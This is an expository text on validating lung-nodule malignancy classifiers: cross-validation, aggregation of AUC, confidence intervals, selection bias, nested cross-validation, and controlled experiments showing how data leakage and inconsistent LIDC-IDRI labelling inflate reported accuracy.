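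How much this matters depends on the step and the data. Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, fitted every such step inside the training folds for a set of 400 patient records. Fitting the preprocessing on all the records instead changed mean accuracy by less than 0.01, but their classes were very easy to separate and the records had only 24 predictors. The danger is much greater when a step uses the labels to pick a few features out of thousands.

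Any validation patients also have to come out of the nine training folds. The model then scores the nodules in the test fold, once.

### Putting the ten results together

Let fold k contain nₖ nodules, of which the model classifies cₖ correctly. There are two ways to combine the folds:

- pooled accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₁₀)
- fold-averaged accuracy = (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c₁₀/n₁₀) / 10

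Sensitivity is calculated the same way, using only the malignant nodules, and specificity using only the benign ones. The two formulas agree when all the folds are the same size. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example where they differ. A model gets 9 of 10 cases right in a small fold and 72 of 90 in a large one. The fold average is 85%, but the model got 81% of all 100 cases right.

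AUC needs more care because it compares nodules with each other. The example data have 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a malignant and a benign nodule. A pooled AUC uses all of them, but in 81,000 of them the two scores come from different models, which may use the scale differently. Suppose one model scores a cancer 0.9 and a benign nodule 0.6, while another scores a cancer 0.5 and a benign nodule 0.2. Each model ranks its own pair correctly, so the fold-averaged AUC is 1. The pooled AUC is only 0.75 because the second cancer ranks below the first benign nodule.

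Pooling also biases the AUC downward. If a fold contains many cancers by chance, the other nine contain fewer, and a model trained on them tends to score every nodule lower. The cancers in that fold then rank too low against benign nodules in other folds. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of classifiers for eye-movement recordings, measured the effect by shuffling the labels, which should bring the AUC to 0.5. In one task, telling native from non-native readers, the pooled AUC averaged 0.41 with unbalanced folds and 0.48 to 0.49 with balanced ones. With the real labels and balanced folds, the pooled and fold-averaged AUCs differed by a median of only 0.002.

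Fold averages, by contrast, become erratic when folds contain few cases. *Validating the Validation* (2019) re-examined a drug-discovery comparison in which one data set had fold AUCs of 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56. The middle fold held three compounds, two active and one inactive, so its AUC could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, yet it counted for a third of the average. The AUC is undefined for a fold with no cancers.

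*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes a method that avoids both problems by holding out one malignant-benign pair at a time and comparing only the two scores from the same model. The example data would require training 90,000 models, which is infeasible for most neural networks. Balanced folds with ten or more cancers each are the practical compromise, and authors should state which AUC they report.

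### Why ten folds

With more folds, each model trains on more of the data, so it is closer to the final model, but the developer has to train more models. To find a good balance, Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, ran two simple learning algorithms more than half a million times on six real data sets and one with random labels. One algorithm built decision trees, and the other was a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were unrelated. For each data set, Kohavi drew a training sample, ran cross-validation on it, and compared the result with the accuracy on the many cases left over.

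| Folds | Share of data in each training set | Models to train for 1,000 nodules | Result in Kohavi's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | Accuracy clearly underestimated, high variance |
| 5 | 80% | 5 | Accuracy underestimated, but less |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | Mostly good estimates |
| 20 | 95% | 20 | Almost no bias |
| Leave-one-out | 99.9% | 1,000 | High variance for decision trees on three of the seven data sets |

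Stratified folds did better than unstratified ones on both bias and variance. Kohavi recommended stratified 10-fold cross-validation even when computing power allowed more folds. Breiman and his colleagues had already settled on ten folds in 1984 for CART, an influential decision-tree program.

Kohavi recommended ten folds for choosing between models. A small underestimate does little harm there, because it lowers all the candidates' scores by about the same amount. It matters more when the score itself is the reported result, although an underestimate errs on the side of caution. Kohavi's experiments predate modern neural networks, so they don't establish that ten is the best number for a nodule classifier. Many developers of large networks use five folds to save computing time.

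Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every fold is a single case, can give a very inaccurate estimate. Kohavi's example uses 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, and a program that always predicts the most common species in its training data. The program should be right a third of the time. But when one flower is left out, the training data contains 49 flowers of that species and 50 of each of the others, so the program is wrong every time and its estimated accuracy is 0%. The estimate also looks perfectly stable, because every fold gives the same result.

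### Which model the score describes

Strictly speaking, a cross-validated AUC of 0.90 describes the procedure used to build a classifier rather than the classifier itself, because the score comes from ten other models built with that procedure. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, a guide for cancer researchers, likewise attributes the error rate to the model-building algorithm, not to any specific model.

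A cross-validated score can be read as an estimate of the error of the model trained on the data at hand, or of the average error of all the models that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same size, drawn from the same kind of patient. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the score estimates the average error more precisely than the error of the particular model. For a given set of inputs, the score is statistically independent of that model's error. The score depends only on the residuals, the scatter of the data around the fitted line, while the model's true error depends on where the line lies, and in this kind of regression the residuals and the line's position vary independently.

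For nodules, this would mean that a developer whose 600 patients produced an unusually bad model might see no sign of it in the cross-validated score. The proof covers only linear regression, so the evidence for other models comes from simulations. Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between score and true error in logistic regression, and a weak one in models with a penalty on complexity, which is closer to how developers train nodule classifiers. The distinction also fades when a model has a fixed number of parameters and the data set grows very large, but nodule networks often have far more parameters than training cases, so it would be unwise to count on that.

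Statisticians disagree about whether to use cross-validation to estimate the error of one trained classifier. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against it, while Bates and colleagues think an interval for that error is still useful if it is wide enough. Direct evidence about a finished model comes from running it on patients whose data were not used to build it.

The score also tends to slightly underestimate the final model's performance, because each of the ten models trains on 90% of the data and the final model trains on all of it. In the example, the final model learns from 100 cancers instead of 90, which is likely to help a little. This bias is usually smaller than the uncertainty from having so few cancers.

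### How wide the error bars should be

Suppose the ten models together catch 90 of the 100 cancers. Even if they all behaved identically, they might have caught 86 or 94 in another 100 patients with cancer. The standard error of a share p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 84% to 96%.

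Kohavi showed that this formula holds for any number of folds if the models in all the rounds make the same predictions. The interval therefore shrinks only with more cancers, not more folds. A margin of 3 points takes about 400 cancers, and a margin of 2 points takes about 860.

Results from a single fold are much less precise. With 10 cancers per fold, each missed cancer lowers the fold's sensitivity by 10 percentage points. If the true sensitivity is 90%, a fold has a 35% chance of showing 100% and a 7% chance of showing 70% or less. Across ten folds, the odds are about even that at least one shows 70% or less. Chance alone can therefore explain fold results ranging from 70% to 100%, so this spread doesn't by itself show that the classifier is unstable or that something is wrong with the worst fold.

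Many papers report the average of the ten fold scores plus or minus their standard deviation. In the example this would be about 90% ± 9.5 points, which measures how much single folds vary and is a poor guide to how precise the average is. Dividing by √10 gives 3 points again, which would be a proper standard error if the ten results were independent. They are not, because any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds, and a patient with a misleading scan influences nine of the ten models.

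Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can correct for this in general using the results of one cross-validation run. The variance of the averaged score has three parts. For n cases in K folds it is

variance = (1/n) × a₁ + ((n/K − 1)/n) × a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) × a₃

where a₁ is the variance of a single case's error, a₂ the covariance between two cases in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two cases in different folds. The usual standard error keeps only the first term. With 1,000 nodules and ten folds, the weights are 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9. The weights on the covariances are so large that if a₂ and a₃ are each just a thousandth of a₁, the true variance is already twice what the usual formula gives. A single run offers no reliable way to detect covariances that small.

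Bates and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which were informative. Confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. The same factor would turn the 6 points above into nearly 10. The simulation was a hard case, and the right factor for a given nodule study could be smaller. With 100 cases and 20 features, the intervals missed the model's true error 14% to 18% of the time.

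Their remedy gets accurate error bars by repeating cross-validation many times inside subsets of the data and comparing each result with the score on a fold it did not use, to estimate how far the scores are from the true accuracy. They call this nested cross-validation, but it is a different procedure from the nested cross-validation used for tuning.

Repeating ordinary cross-validation with new random splits takes less computation and is more common. *Estimating misclassification error* cites 10 to 30 repetitions as accepted practice. Repetition averages out the effect of any one random split, but it reuses the same patients, so the score can become more stable without becoming more accurate. Yang and Zhao describe the range of their 15 fold scores as a measure of stability, not of confidence about an independent population.

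A ± sign alone doesn't show which source of random variation a figure measures. Parveen and Zia report a pooled AUC of 0.8425 ± 0.0085, where 0.0085 is the standard deviation over three training runs with different random starting points but the same folds and patients. For about 254 malignant and 510 benign nodules, the standard formula for the standard error of an AUC gives about 0.017 from the choice of patients alone, which is about twice as large.

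### The best of twenty designs

Developers use cross-validation both to choose a model and to assess it. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first clearly separating these two uses. Using the same scores for both makes the chosen model's score too high.

Suppose a team tries 20 designs on the same 200 cases, and each design's true accuracy is 80%. Each measured accuracy varies around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best design will score about 80 + 1.87 × 2.8, or 85%, and the team will publish it as an improvement. The best score would be about 82% with 1,000 cases, and about 87% with 100 designs on 200 cases. Sensitivity is inflated in the same way. Among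 20 designs that each truly catch 90% of cancers, the best will score about 95% on 100 cancers.

These figures assume that the designs make independent errors. In practice, similar networks trained on the same scans fail on many of the same nodules. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the expected inflation is multiplied by √0.5, and the highest score among the 20 designs is about 84% instead of 85%. The expected inflation is therefore larger when the designs differ more from each other.

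Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the size of this effect on simulated data. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 patients in two equal groups and 6,000 random measurements per patient. The measurements were unrelated to the groups, so every possible classifier had a true error rate of 50%. For each data set, they tuned a classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the estimate was over 20 points too low, giving an estimated accuracy above 70% for a classifier whose true accuracy was 50%.

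The effect is smaller with more cases and fewer settings to tune. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, ran 10-fold cross-validation on 13 standard data sets with a classifier that had only two settings. They compared tuning it once on all the data with tuning it separately within each round. Tuning on all the data gave the lower error rate on all 13 data sets. The gap was typically about 0.2 percentage points, but it reached 1.2 points on a breast cancer data set (26.3% versus 27.5%).

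Two tenths of a point can matter because published improvements are often small too. Cawley and Talbot also examined the then-common shortcut of tuning on the first five splits of a data set and reusing the typical settings for all the others. Three classifiers performed about equally under fair testing, but showed a statistically significant difference when one of them was tuned with the shortcut. The shortcut helped most when the tuning method was least reliable, so a comparison can produce the wrong winner even if every method gets the same biased treatment.

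Over-tuning can make a model less accurate as well as making its score less reliable. In another of their experiments, Cawley and Talbot tuned classifiers on 1,000 simulated samples of 64 cases each. The cross-validated error fell steadily throughout tuning, but the true error began to rise after the first 30 to 40 steps because the settings had started to fit chance features of each sample.

### Nested cross-validation

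Nested cross-validation removes this bias by treating tuning as part of training. With ten outer folds and 20 candidate designs, each outer round goes as follows:

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Run a complete 10-fold cross-validation of all 20 designs on the other nine outer folds, again keeping each patient on one side of every split.
3. Choose the design with the best inner score and train it on all nine outer folds.
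4. Test it once on the fold set aside in the first step.

The average of the ten outer results is the score to report. The inner scores are still too high, but they are used only to choose the design. In the example of 20 designs with 80% accuracy, the best one may score 85% in the inner round. The extra 5 points come from chance in the inner nodules, so the design scores about 80% on the outer fold.

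The procedure takes more computing time because it trains 10 × (20 × 10 + 1) = 2,010 models, compared with 200 for ordinary cross-validation of the 20 designs. To get a model for use, the developer then repeats steps 2 and 3 on the full data, which means training another 201 models. The chosen design may differ between outer rounds, so the score applies to the whole process of tuning and training.

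When Varma and Simon applied nested cross-validation to their random data, the average estimated error for the first type of classifier rose from 37.8% to 54.2%, against a true 50%. When the groups really differed, the average estimate for the other type was 35.3%, against a true 32.0%. They attribute the excess to training on 39 patients instead of 40, but that can't explain it in the random data, where more patients would not have helped. A more likely cause there is the one in Kohavi's iris example, because Varma and Simon's outer loop left out one patient at a time, which made that patient's group the smaller one in training.

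In the kidney study, Yang and Zhao nested their entire selection procedure and measured an accuracy of 98.45%, about one percentage point below that of their top-ranked method on the same folds. The winning method also changed between outer folds, which suggests that the ranking among the leading methods was partly luck.

Nesting corrects only for choices that the program makes. If a researcher runs a nested cross-validation, dislikes the result, changes the network and runs it again, the outer folds have influenced the design and the bias returns. Parveen and Zia disclose two related problems that few readers could have discovered from the scores. They used their separate test set of 183 nodules for evaluation at three points during development, decided that it could no longer give an unbiased estimate, and took no figures from it. They also describe their cross-validated results as mildly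 optimistic, because they had chosen some settings using nodules that were later part of the folds.

### Faults that all the folds share

Cross-validation compares parts of a data set with each other, so it can't reveal a fault that runs through all of them, such as a consistent labelling error. Suppose 10 of 100 cancers look like scars, and the radiologists who labelled the data called all ten benign. Models trained on these labels also call the ten benign, and they catch 81 of the other 90. Cross-validation reports a sensitivity of 81 out of 90, or 90%, but the true figure is 81%. Random labelling errors would lower the score, but a consistent error that the model can learn raises it.

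Scanner differences can bias a classifier in the same way. Neha and Shukla describe how slice thickness, scanner make and reconstruction software all shift texture measurements. If most of the malignant nodules in a data set came from a hospital that reconstructs its images sharply, and most of the benign ones from a screening programme with smoother images, a model could separate them by sharpness alone. It would do well in all ten folds but fail in a clinic where every patient is scanned on the same machine. If all the scans came from one type of scanner, the score would be valid for that type but would not show how well the model does on others.

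Cross-validation results also depend on the mix of patients, and they cannot show how a classifier performs on kinds of patients missing from the data. Parveen and Zia left out nodules whose average malignancy rating lay within half a point of the middle of the scale, and a third of the remaining nodules were malignant. Excluding the middle ratings makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the nodules radiologists were least sure about, where a doctor would most want help.

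Developers with data from several hospitals can assign whole hospitals, rather than individual patients, to folds, so that each model is tested on a hospital that was not in its training data. This exposes a model that relies on one hospital's practices. It can't expose a fault common to all the hospitals, such as a shared labelling rule or a policy of scanning only heavy smokers.

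## Controlled experiments: how leakage inflates accuracy

Data leakage happens when information from the test cases reaches a model or its designers before testing. To measure how much it inflates a score, researchers train and test the same model twice on the same data, once with a leaky procedure and once with a sound one. Because nothing else changes, any gap between the two scores beyond chance is due to the leak.

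### Slices of one patient on both sides of the split

Ashames, Demir and colleagues (2024), in *Are deep learning classification results obtained on CT scans fair and interpretable?*, ran this experiment on lung nodules. They took 161 nodules from LIDC-IDRI, 63 with an average malignancy rating of 1.5 or less and 98 with a rating of 3.5 or more. They exported the 1,222 CT slices that showed these nodules and rotated each slice by 2 and 4 degrees in both directions, which brought the total to 6,110 images.

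In the flawed version, they assigned these images to training, validation and test sets at random, whereas in the sound version they assigned whole patients to the sets. They trained three standard image-recognition networks each way, for 50 and for 200 passes through the training data (epochs). They then tested all the networks on 127 images from 16 patients kept out of both versions. The table gives the share of images classified correctly.

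| Network and epochs | Image-level split: test images | Image-level split: new patients | Patient-level split: test images | Patient-level split: new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, 50 | 98% | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| MobileNetV2, 200 | 99% | 67% | 71% | 67% |
| EfficientNetB0, 50 | 99% | 43% | 70% | 68% |
| EfficientNetB0, 200 | 99% | 43% | 72% | 72% |
| VGG16, 50 | 99% | 37% | 69% | 64% |
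| VGG16, 200 | 99% | 37% | 72% | 69% |

The image-level split gave nearly perfect test scores that fell sharply on new patients. The patient-level split gave much lower test scores, but they fell by at most five points on new patients.

Rotated copies of the test images leaked into the training set, as did other slices from the same patients. The team rotated the images before splitting them, so each test image had four near-identical versions elsewhere in the data. About 64% of the images went into the training set, so the chance that none of the four was in it was 0.36⁴, or 1.7%. Roughly 98% of the test images therefore had a rotated copy in the training set, and a program that only matched copies could have scored as well as the networks did. The patient-level split removed the copies, the neighbouring slices and the patient's other slices together, so the experiment can't show how much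 each contributed.

The soundly trained networks also did no better than a program that always answered "malignant". That program would score 73% on the 127 images from new patients, because 93 showed malignant nodules and 34 showed benign ones. Only a MobileNetV2 trained on the image-level split did better, classifying 94 images correctly instead of 93.

Sensitivity and specificity would have shown this, but the comparison reports only accuracy. The best score from a sound test, 72%, means about 91 correct answers. A network could reach that by correctly classifying all 34 benign images and 57 of the 93 malignant ones, for a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 100%, or by correctly classifying 91 malignant images and no benign ones, for a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 0%. VGG16 with the image-level split got 47 images right, so it missed at least 46 of the 93 malignant ones.

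The differences between networks on new patients are hard to interpret because each of the 16 patients contributed about eight images, so misjudging one patient could lower accuracy by six percentage points. MobileNetV2 did about as well on new patients however the team had split the training data, so the leak gave it a false test score without making it worse. It is unclear why the other two networks did so badly.

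Ashames and colleagues also used heat maps to estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the networks' answers, and tabulated the results for six nodules. The networks received whole chest slices, in which a 10 mm nodule is only six or seven pixels wide once the slice has been shrunk to VGG16's input size. In all six cases, the average heat inside the nodule was lower for the network with the image-level split, and in two it was zero. This fits the idea that the network recognised patients by other parts of the chest. The evidence that the soundly trained networks had learned to judge nodules is weaker, since the correlation between their heat maps and the nodules' shapes stayed below 0.08.

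### Brain scans with real and random labels

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) studied the same fault using brain scans. They trained three networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using single slices of MRI scans. They split the data by person in one version and by slice in the other. They also made a control data set by giving each person a random label, so the labels had no real relation to the scans.

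| Data set | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

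The random labels show how the leak works. A network can't predict a randomly assigned label from a brain scan, but it can learn that a particular brain is labeled "Alzheimer's" and apply that label to other slices of the same brain. With the Parkinson's data, the networks did no better than guessing for new people but looked almost perfect under the slice-level split.

The leak added about 30 percentage points to accuracy on the two large Alzheimer's sets and about 45 on the other sets. Cutting the OASIS data from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy without the leak by about 12 points but raised accuracy with the leak to 99%, perhaps because the networks had fewer brains to memorize. A researcher who used the flawed split would see no sign that the data set was too small.

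Both versions used nested cross-validation, which keeps the test folds out of tuning. This did not prevent leakage in the version with the flawed split, because slices from the same person were on both sides of every split. Yagis and colleagues note that their networks overfitted heavily even with the sound split, so better training might have raised the scores from that split and narrowed the gap.

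Similar leaks occur wherever one person contributes several records. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, trained a classifier to recognise Parkinson's disease from 195 voice recordings of 32 people. Its AUC was 0.89 when they split the data by recording and 0.69 when they split it by person. In a second data set, with about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients, a model seemed to explain a tenth of the variation in disease severity but explained none of it for new patients. *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models* reports that splitting each patient's data points across the training and test sets raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by 21.8%.

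### Copies hidden in a public data set

A developer can also inherit a leak by downloading data that someone else has already split into training and test sets. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* examined a popular brain tumour collection on Kaggle, a website for sharing data sets and running competitions. Of its test images, 79% had a copy in the training set, and most of the copies were mirrored or rotated. The collection's makers had imported 1,755 slices between two and five times each. Comparing file names or exact pixel values would miss many of these copies, because mirroring an image moves its pixels.

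When the researchers kept all images of a patient together, accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.8 percentage points, mostly on images that otherwise had a copy or another image of the same patient in the training folds. The gap for lung nodules was much larger, at about 25 to 30 points. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so leakage can inflate it less on an easy task, where accuracy is already high without leakage.

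The same collection had another problem that grouping by patient did not solve. Nearly all the images without a tumour came from one source, and all the training images of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, came from another. A model could therefore separate the two groups partly by differences in how images from the two sources looked.

### Choosing measurements before the split

Many nodule classifiers use radiomics, which turns a scan into hundreds or thousands of measurements of texture and shape. Developers usually keep only the most useful measurements. If they choose them by comparing benign and malignant cases in the whole data set, the labels of the test cases influence the choice.

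A calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 50 benign and 50 malignant nodules, and 500 independent measurements that are all pure noise. In the 20 measurements that differ most between the groups by chance, the group averages will each be about 0.49 standard deviations apart. Added together with the right signs, these measurements separate the groups by √20 × 0.49, or 2.2 standard deviations. In the model of two overlapping bell curves, that corresponds to an AUC of 0.94. Ten-fold cross-validation after the selection would give a similar figure, because the nodules in every test fold were used to choose the 20 measurements. On new nodules the AUC would be 0.5. Real radiomic measurements are correlated with each other, so the effect in practice is usually smaller.

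*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection* (Demircioğlu, 2021) measured this effect on ten public radiomics data sets. The experiment combined seven ways of choosing measurements with several types of classifier, fitting over 50,000 models. For each data set, it compared the best AUC from 10-fold cross-validation when the measurements were chosen before the split with the best AUC when they were chosen again in each round, using only that round's training folds. Six of the data sets are shown here.

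| Data set | Patients | Measurements | AUC, selected inside the folds | AUC, selected before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI (Toivonen) | 100 | 7,105 | 0.854 | 1.000 |
| Lung cancer CT (Moffitt) | 183 | 1,004 | 0.621 | 0.770 |
| Lung cancer CT (Maastro) | 211 | 1,004 | 0.725 | 0.855 |
| Lung cancer CT (HarvardRT) | 293 | 1,004 | 0.636 | 0.765 |
| Prostate MRI (Song) | 260 | 264 | 0.965 | 0.985 |
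| Lung cancer PET (Carvalho) | 262 | 117 | 0.646 | 0.687 |

The flawed order gave a higher AUC on all ten data sets, by 0.02 to 0.15, though two of the gains could be due to chance. The gain tended to be larger when there were more measurements per patient. The AUCs from the correct order are probably somewhat too high as well, because each comes from the best of many models tried on the same folds.

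A small increase in AUC can come with a large change in the number of missed cancers. For one combination of methods on the Toivonen data, where 80 of the 100 patients had the more aggressive cancer, the flawed version's AUC was only 0.07 higher than the sound version's, but it detected 74 of the 80 cases instead of 54. Part of that difference came from moving along the ROC curve, because the flawed version's specificity was also lower, at 50% instead of 65%.

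Datta and Miranda Soberanis compared two ways of selecting measurements that papers often describe in the same way. They used blood samples from 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. When they picked the 50 measurements that differed most between patients and healthy people before splitting the data, the AUC was 0.998. When they repeated the selection inside each training fold, it was 0.711. They then picked the 50 measurements that varied most across all the people, without using the diagnosis. The AUC was about 0.5 whether they did this before or after splitting, so the leak came from using the labels. This agrees with Yang and Zhao's result for kidney disease, where fitting the preprocessing on all the records barely changed the accuracy.

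Gidwani, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Inconsistent Partitioning and Unproductive Feature Associations Yield Idealized Radiomic Models*, used randomly generated measurements to reproduce common faults in published radiomics studies. Faults in how they divided the data multiplied the accuracy by 1.4, which would raise the 50% accuracy of random guessing to 70%. Once they corrected the faults, the AUC returned to about 0.5.

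### Correcting for scanners before the split

Developers who combine scans from several hospitals often first try to remove the differences between scanners. ComBat, one of the methods Neha and Shukla list, estimates how each scanner shifts and stretches the measurements and reverses those changes. If a developer fits ComBat on all the scans, the test scans help determine the correction. Developers can also give it the diagnoses so that it preserves real differences between benign and malignant nodules. If those include the diagnoses for the test scans, the test labels affect the corrected data too.

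Datta and Miranda Soberanis note that such a correction would also need to be done inside the folds, but they left it out of their experiment. Their results for selection suggest that the leak would be small if the correction ignores the labels and could be large if it uses them. This is only an extrapolation, though, because a correction changes every value in the data, while selection only discards some.

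Skipping the correction has its own risk, even with a sound split. The blood samples came from two recruitment groups, one made up almost entirely of patients. Among people with Parkinson's disease, a classifier identified which group a sample came from with an AUC of 0.91. Part of the apparent disease signal could therefore have come from when or how the samples were collected. In a subset with equal numbers of patients and healthy people from the same group, the AUC for diagnosis was still 0.84, so the disease signal was probably real. In the kidney data, Yang and Zhao found that classifiers given only a list of which values were missing reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88.

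### Balancing the classes before the split

When cancers are rare, a classifier can score well in training by labeling nearly everything benign. Developers often prevent this by oversampling, which means adding extra cancer cases to the training data, most simply by copying existing ones.

Suppose the data contain 100 malignant and 900 benign nodules, and the developer adds eight copies of each malignant one to even out the classes, so that each appears nine times. If the developer then randomly splits the data into ten folds, the chance that all nine land in the same fold is one in 100 million. Practically every malignant nodule in a test fold therefore has a copy in the training data. A program that labeled a nodule malignant only when it found such a copy would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 100%, even though it had learned nothing about how malignant and benign nodules differ.

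A more common method, SMOTE, creates artificial cases partway between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours. If the real case later falls into the test set, the training set may contain artificial cases with the same label that are very similar to it, though not exact copies.

Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, compared oversampling before and after the cross-validation split on 15 radiomics data sets. Oversampling before the split raised the AUC by up to 0.34, and sensitivity and specificity each by more than 30 percentage points. Someone trying to raise specificity without losing sensitivity could therefore mistake the leak for success. Oversampling before the split also made the predicted risks look more accurate than they were.

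The gain in AUC grew by roughly 0.10 for each step in the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, until the AUC approached 1. Methods that even out the classes by discarding cases from the larger one changed the AUC by at most 0.04, because they create no copies. On data with random outcomes, the flawed order produced AUCs of up to 0.90.

*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.95 on random data with SMOTE. The gain can also be much smaller. In *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, oversampling, selecting measurements and augmenting images before the split raised F1 scores by 5% to 71%, depending on the task. The increase was 46% for distinguishing tissue patterns in lung cancer.

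### Explaining a published score

The researchers introduced these faults on purpose, except for the copies already in the Kaggle collection. Their results show how much a fault inflates accuracy, but only a survey of published methods can show how common it is. An experiment can also test whether a fault is enough to explain a particular published result.

*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* rebuilt the methods of eleven studies that used electrical recordings of the uterus to predict preterm birth, oversampling either before or after the split. The rebuilt methods came close to the published scores only when oversampling came before the split. Yagis and colleagues had even stronger evidence against an Alzheimer's classifier with a published accuracy of 96%. On the same data, their own networks scored about 97% when they split by slice and 66% when they split by person,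 and the original code appeared to split by slice.

Other cases are less certain. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes a failed attempt to replicate a classifier of brain scans with a published accuracy of up to 99.99%. Splitting by slice instead of by person brought the results much closer to the original, but the median accuracy was still only 84%, so leakage can explain at most part of the gap. Demircioğlu estimated that a published AUC of 0.85 for finding invisible bone metastases on CT would be about 0.65 to 0.70 without early oversampling. That estimate comes from the general trend across the 15 data sets, not from a reanalysis of the study's data.

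A very high score doesn't prove leakage either, because some groups, such as those in Yang and Zhao's kidney data, are easy to tell apart even when the data are split correctly.

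## Cross-validated results on the LIDC-IDRI scans

Splitting the data by patient prevents the worst leaks between training and test sets, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are correct or the test cases typical. Both problems affect LIDC-IDRI, the data set used in most neural-network studies of nodule classification. It comes with ratings instead of ready-made labels, so each research team must decide which nodules to count as benign, which to count as malignant, and which to leave out. Two teams can follow sound procedures on the same 1,018 scans and end up with tests of very different difficulty.

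### From four opinions to one label

*Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the radiologists assumed every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker when they rated malignancy from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (highly suspicious). The ratings therefore don't reflect the patient's real age and sex, which the Brock model uses.

Researchers usually keep only nodules that at least three of the four radiologists marked. *ProCAN* (2020), which describes a typical neural network for this task, follows this rule and takes the median of the radiologists' ratings. Other teams take the mean. Most teams then drop nodules whose combined rating is 3, and some drop everything between 2.5 and 3.5. The table applies three such rules to invented ratings.

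| Four ratings | Mean | Median | Mean, dropping 3 | Median, dropping 3 | Mean, dropping 2.5 to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.75 | 3 | Benign | Dropped | Dropped |
| 2, 3, 3, 5 | 3.25 | 3 | Malignant | Dropped | Dropped |
| 2, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 2.5 | Dropped | Benign | Dropped |
| 3, 4, 5, 5 | 4.25 | 4.5 | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant |

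With three or four ratings, the mean and the median never give a nodule opposite labels. They differ only in which nodules they drop, and the median drops more because it equals exactly 3 more often. All of these rules tend to remove the hard nodules, including those that only one or two radiologists marked, so cross-validation tests the classifier on the easier ones.

LIDC-IDRI includes diagnoses for 157 patients, some of them recorded as "unknown". Zhang and colleagues call nodules without a tissue diagnosis "unsure data" and argue that a model trained on them can only imitate radiologists' reasoning.

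### Seven papers and seven sets of nodules

Baltatzis and colleagues compared seven papers that reported results on LIDC-IDRI. The first four columns below are their figures, and the last is the accuracy of a program that calls every nodule benign.

| Method | Benign nodules | Malignant nodules | Reported accuracy | Calling all benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-Global | 442 | 406 | 89.8% | 52% |
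| DeepLung | 554 | 450 | 90.4% | 55% |
| Lightweight multi-section network | 857 | 448 | 93.2% | 66% |
| Interpretable hierarchical network | 3,212 | 1,040 | 84.2% | 76% |
| NoduleX | 394 | 270 | 93.2% | 59% |
| Multi-crop network | 880 | 495 | 87.1% | 64% |
| Multi-task network with ranking loss | 972 | 450 | 93.5% | 68% |

The totals run from 664 to 4,252 nodules. Most of the papers said they followed earlier work, but few gave the exact steps or listed their scans. The accuracies can't be ranked because the sets of nodules differ. For example, the hierarchical network has the lowest accuracy, but it also used by far the most nodules, and the table doesn't show how it would have done on the 664 that NoduleX used.

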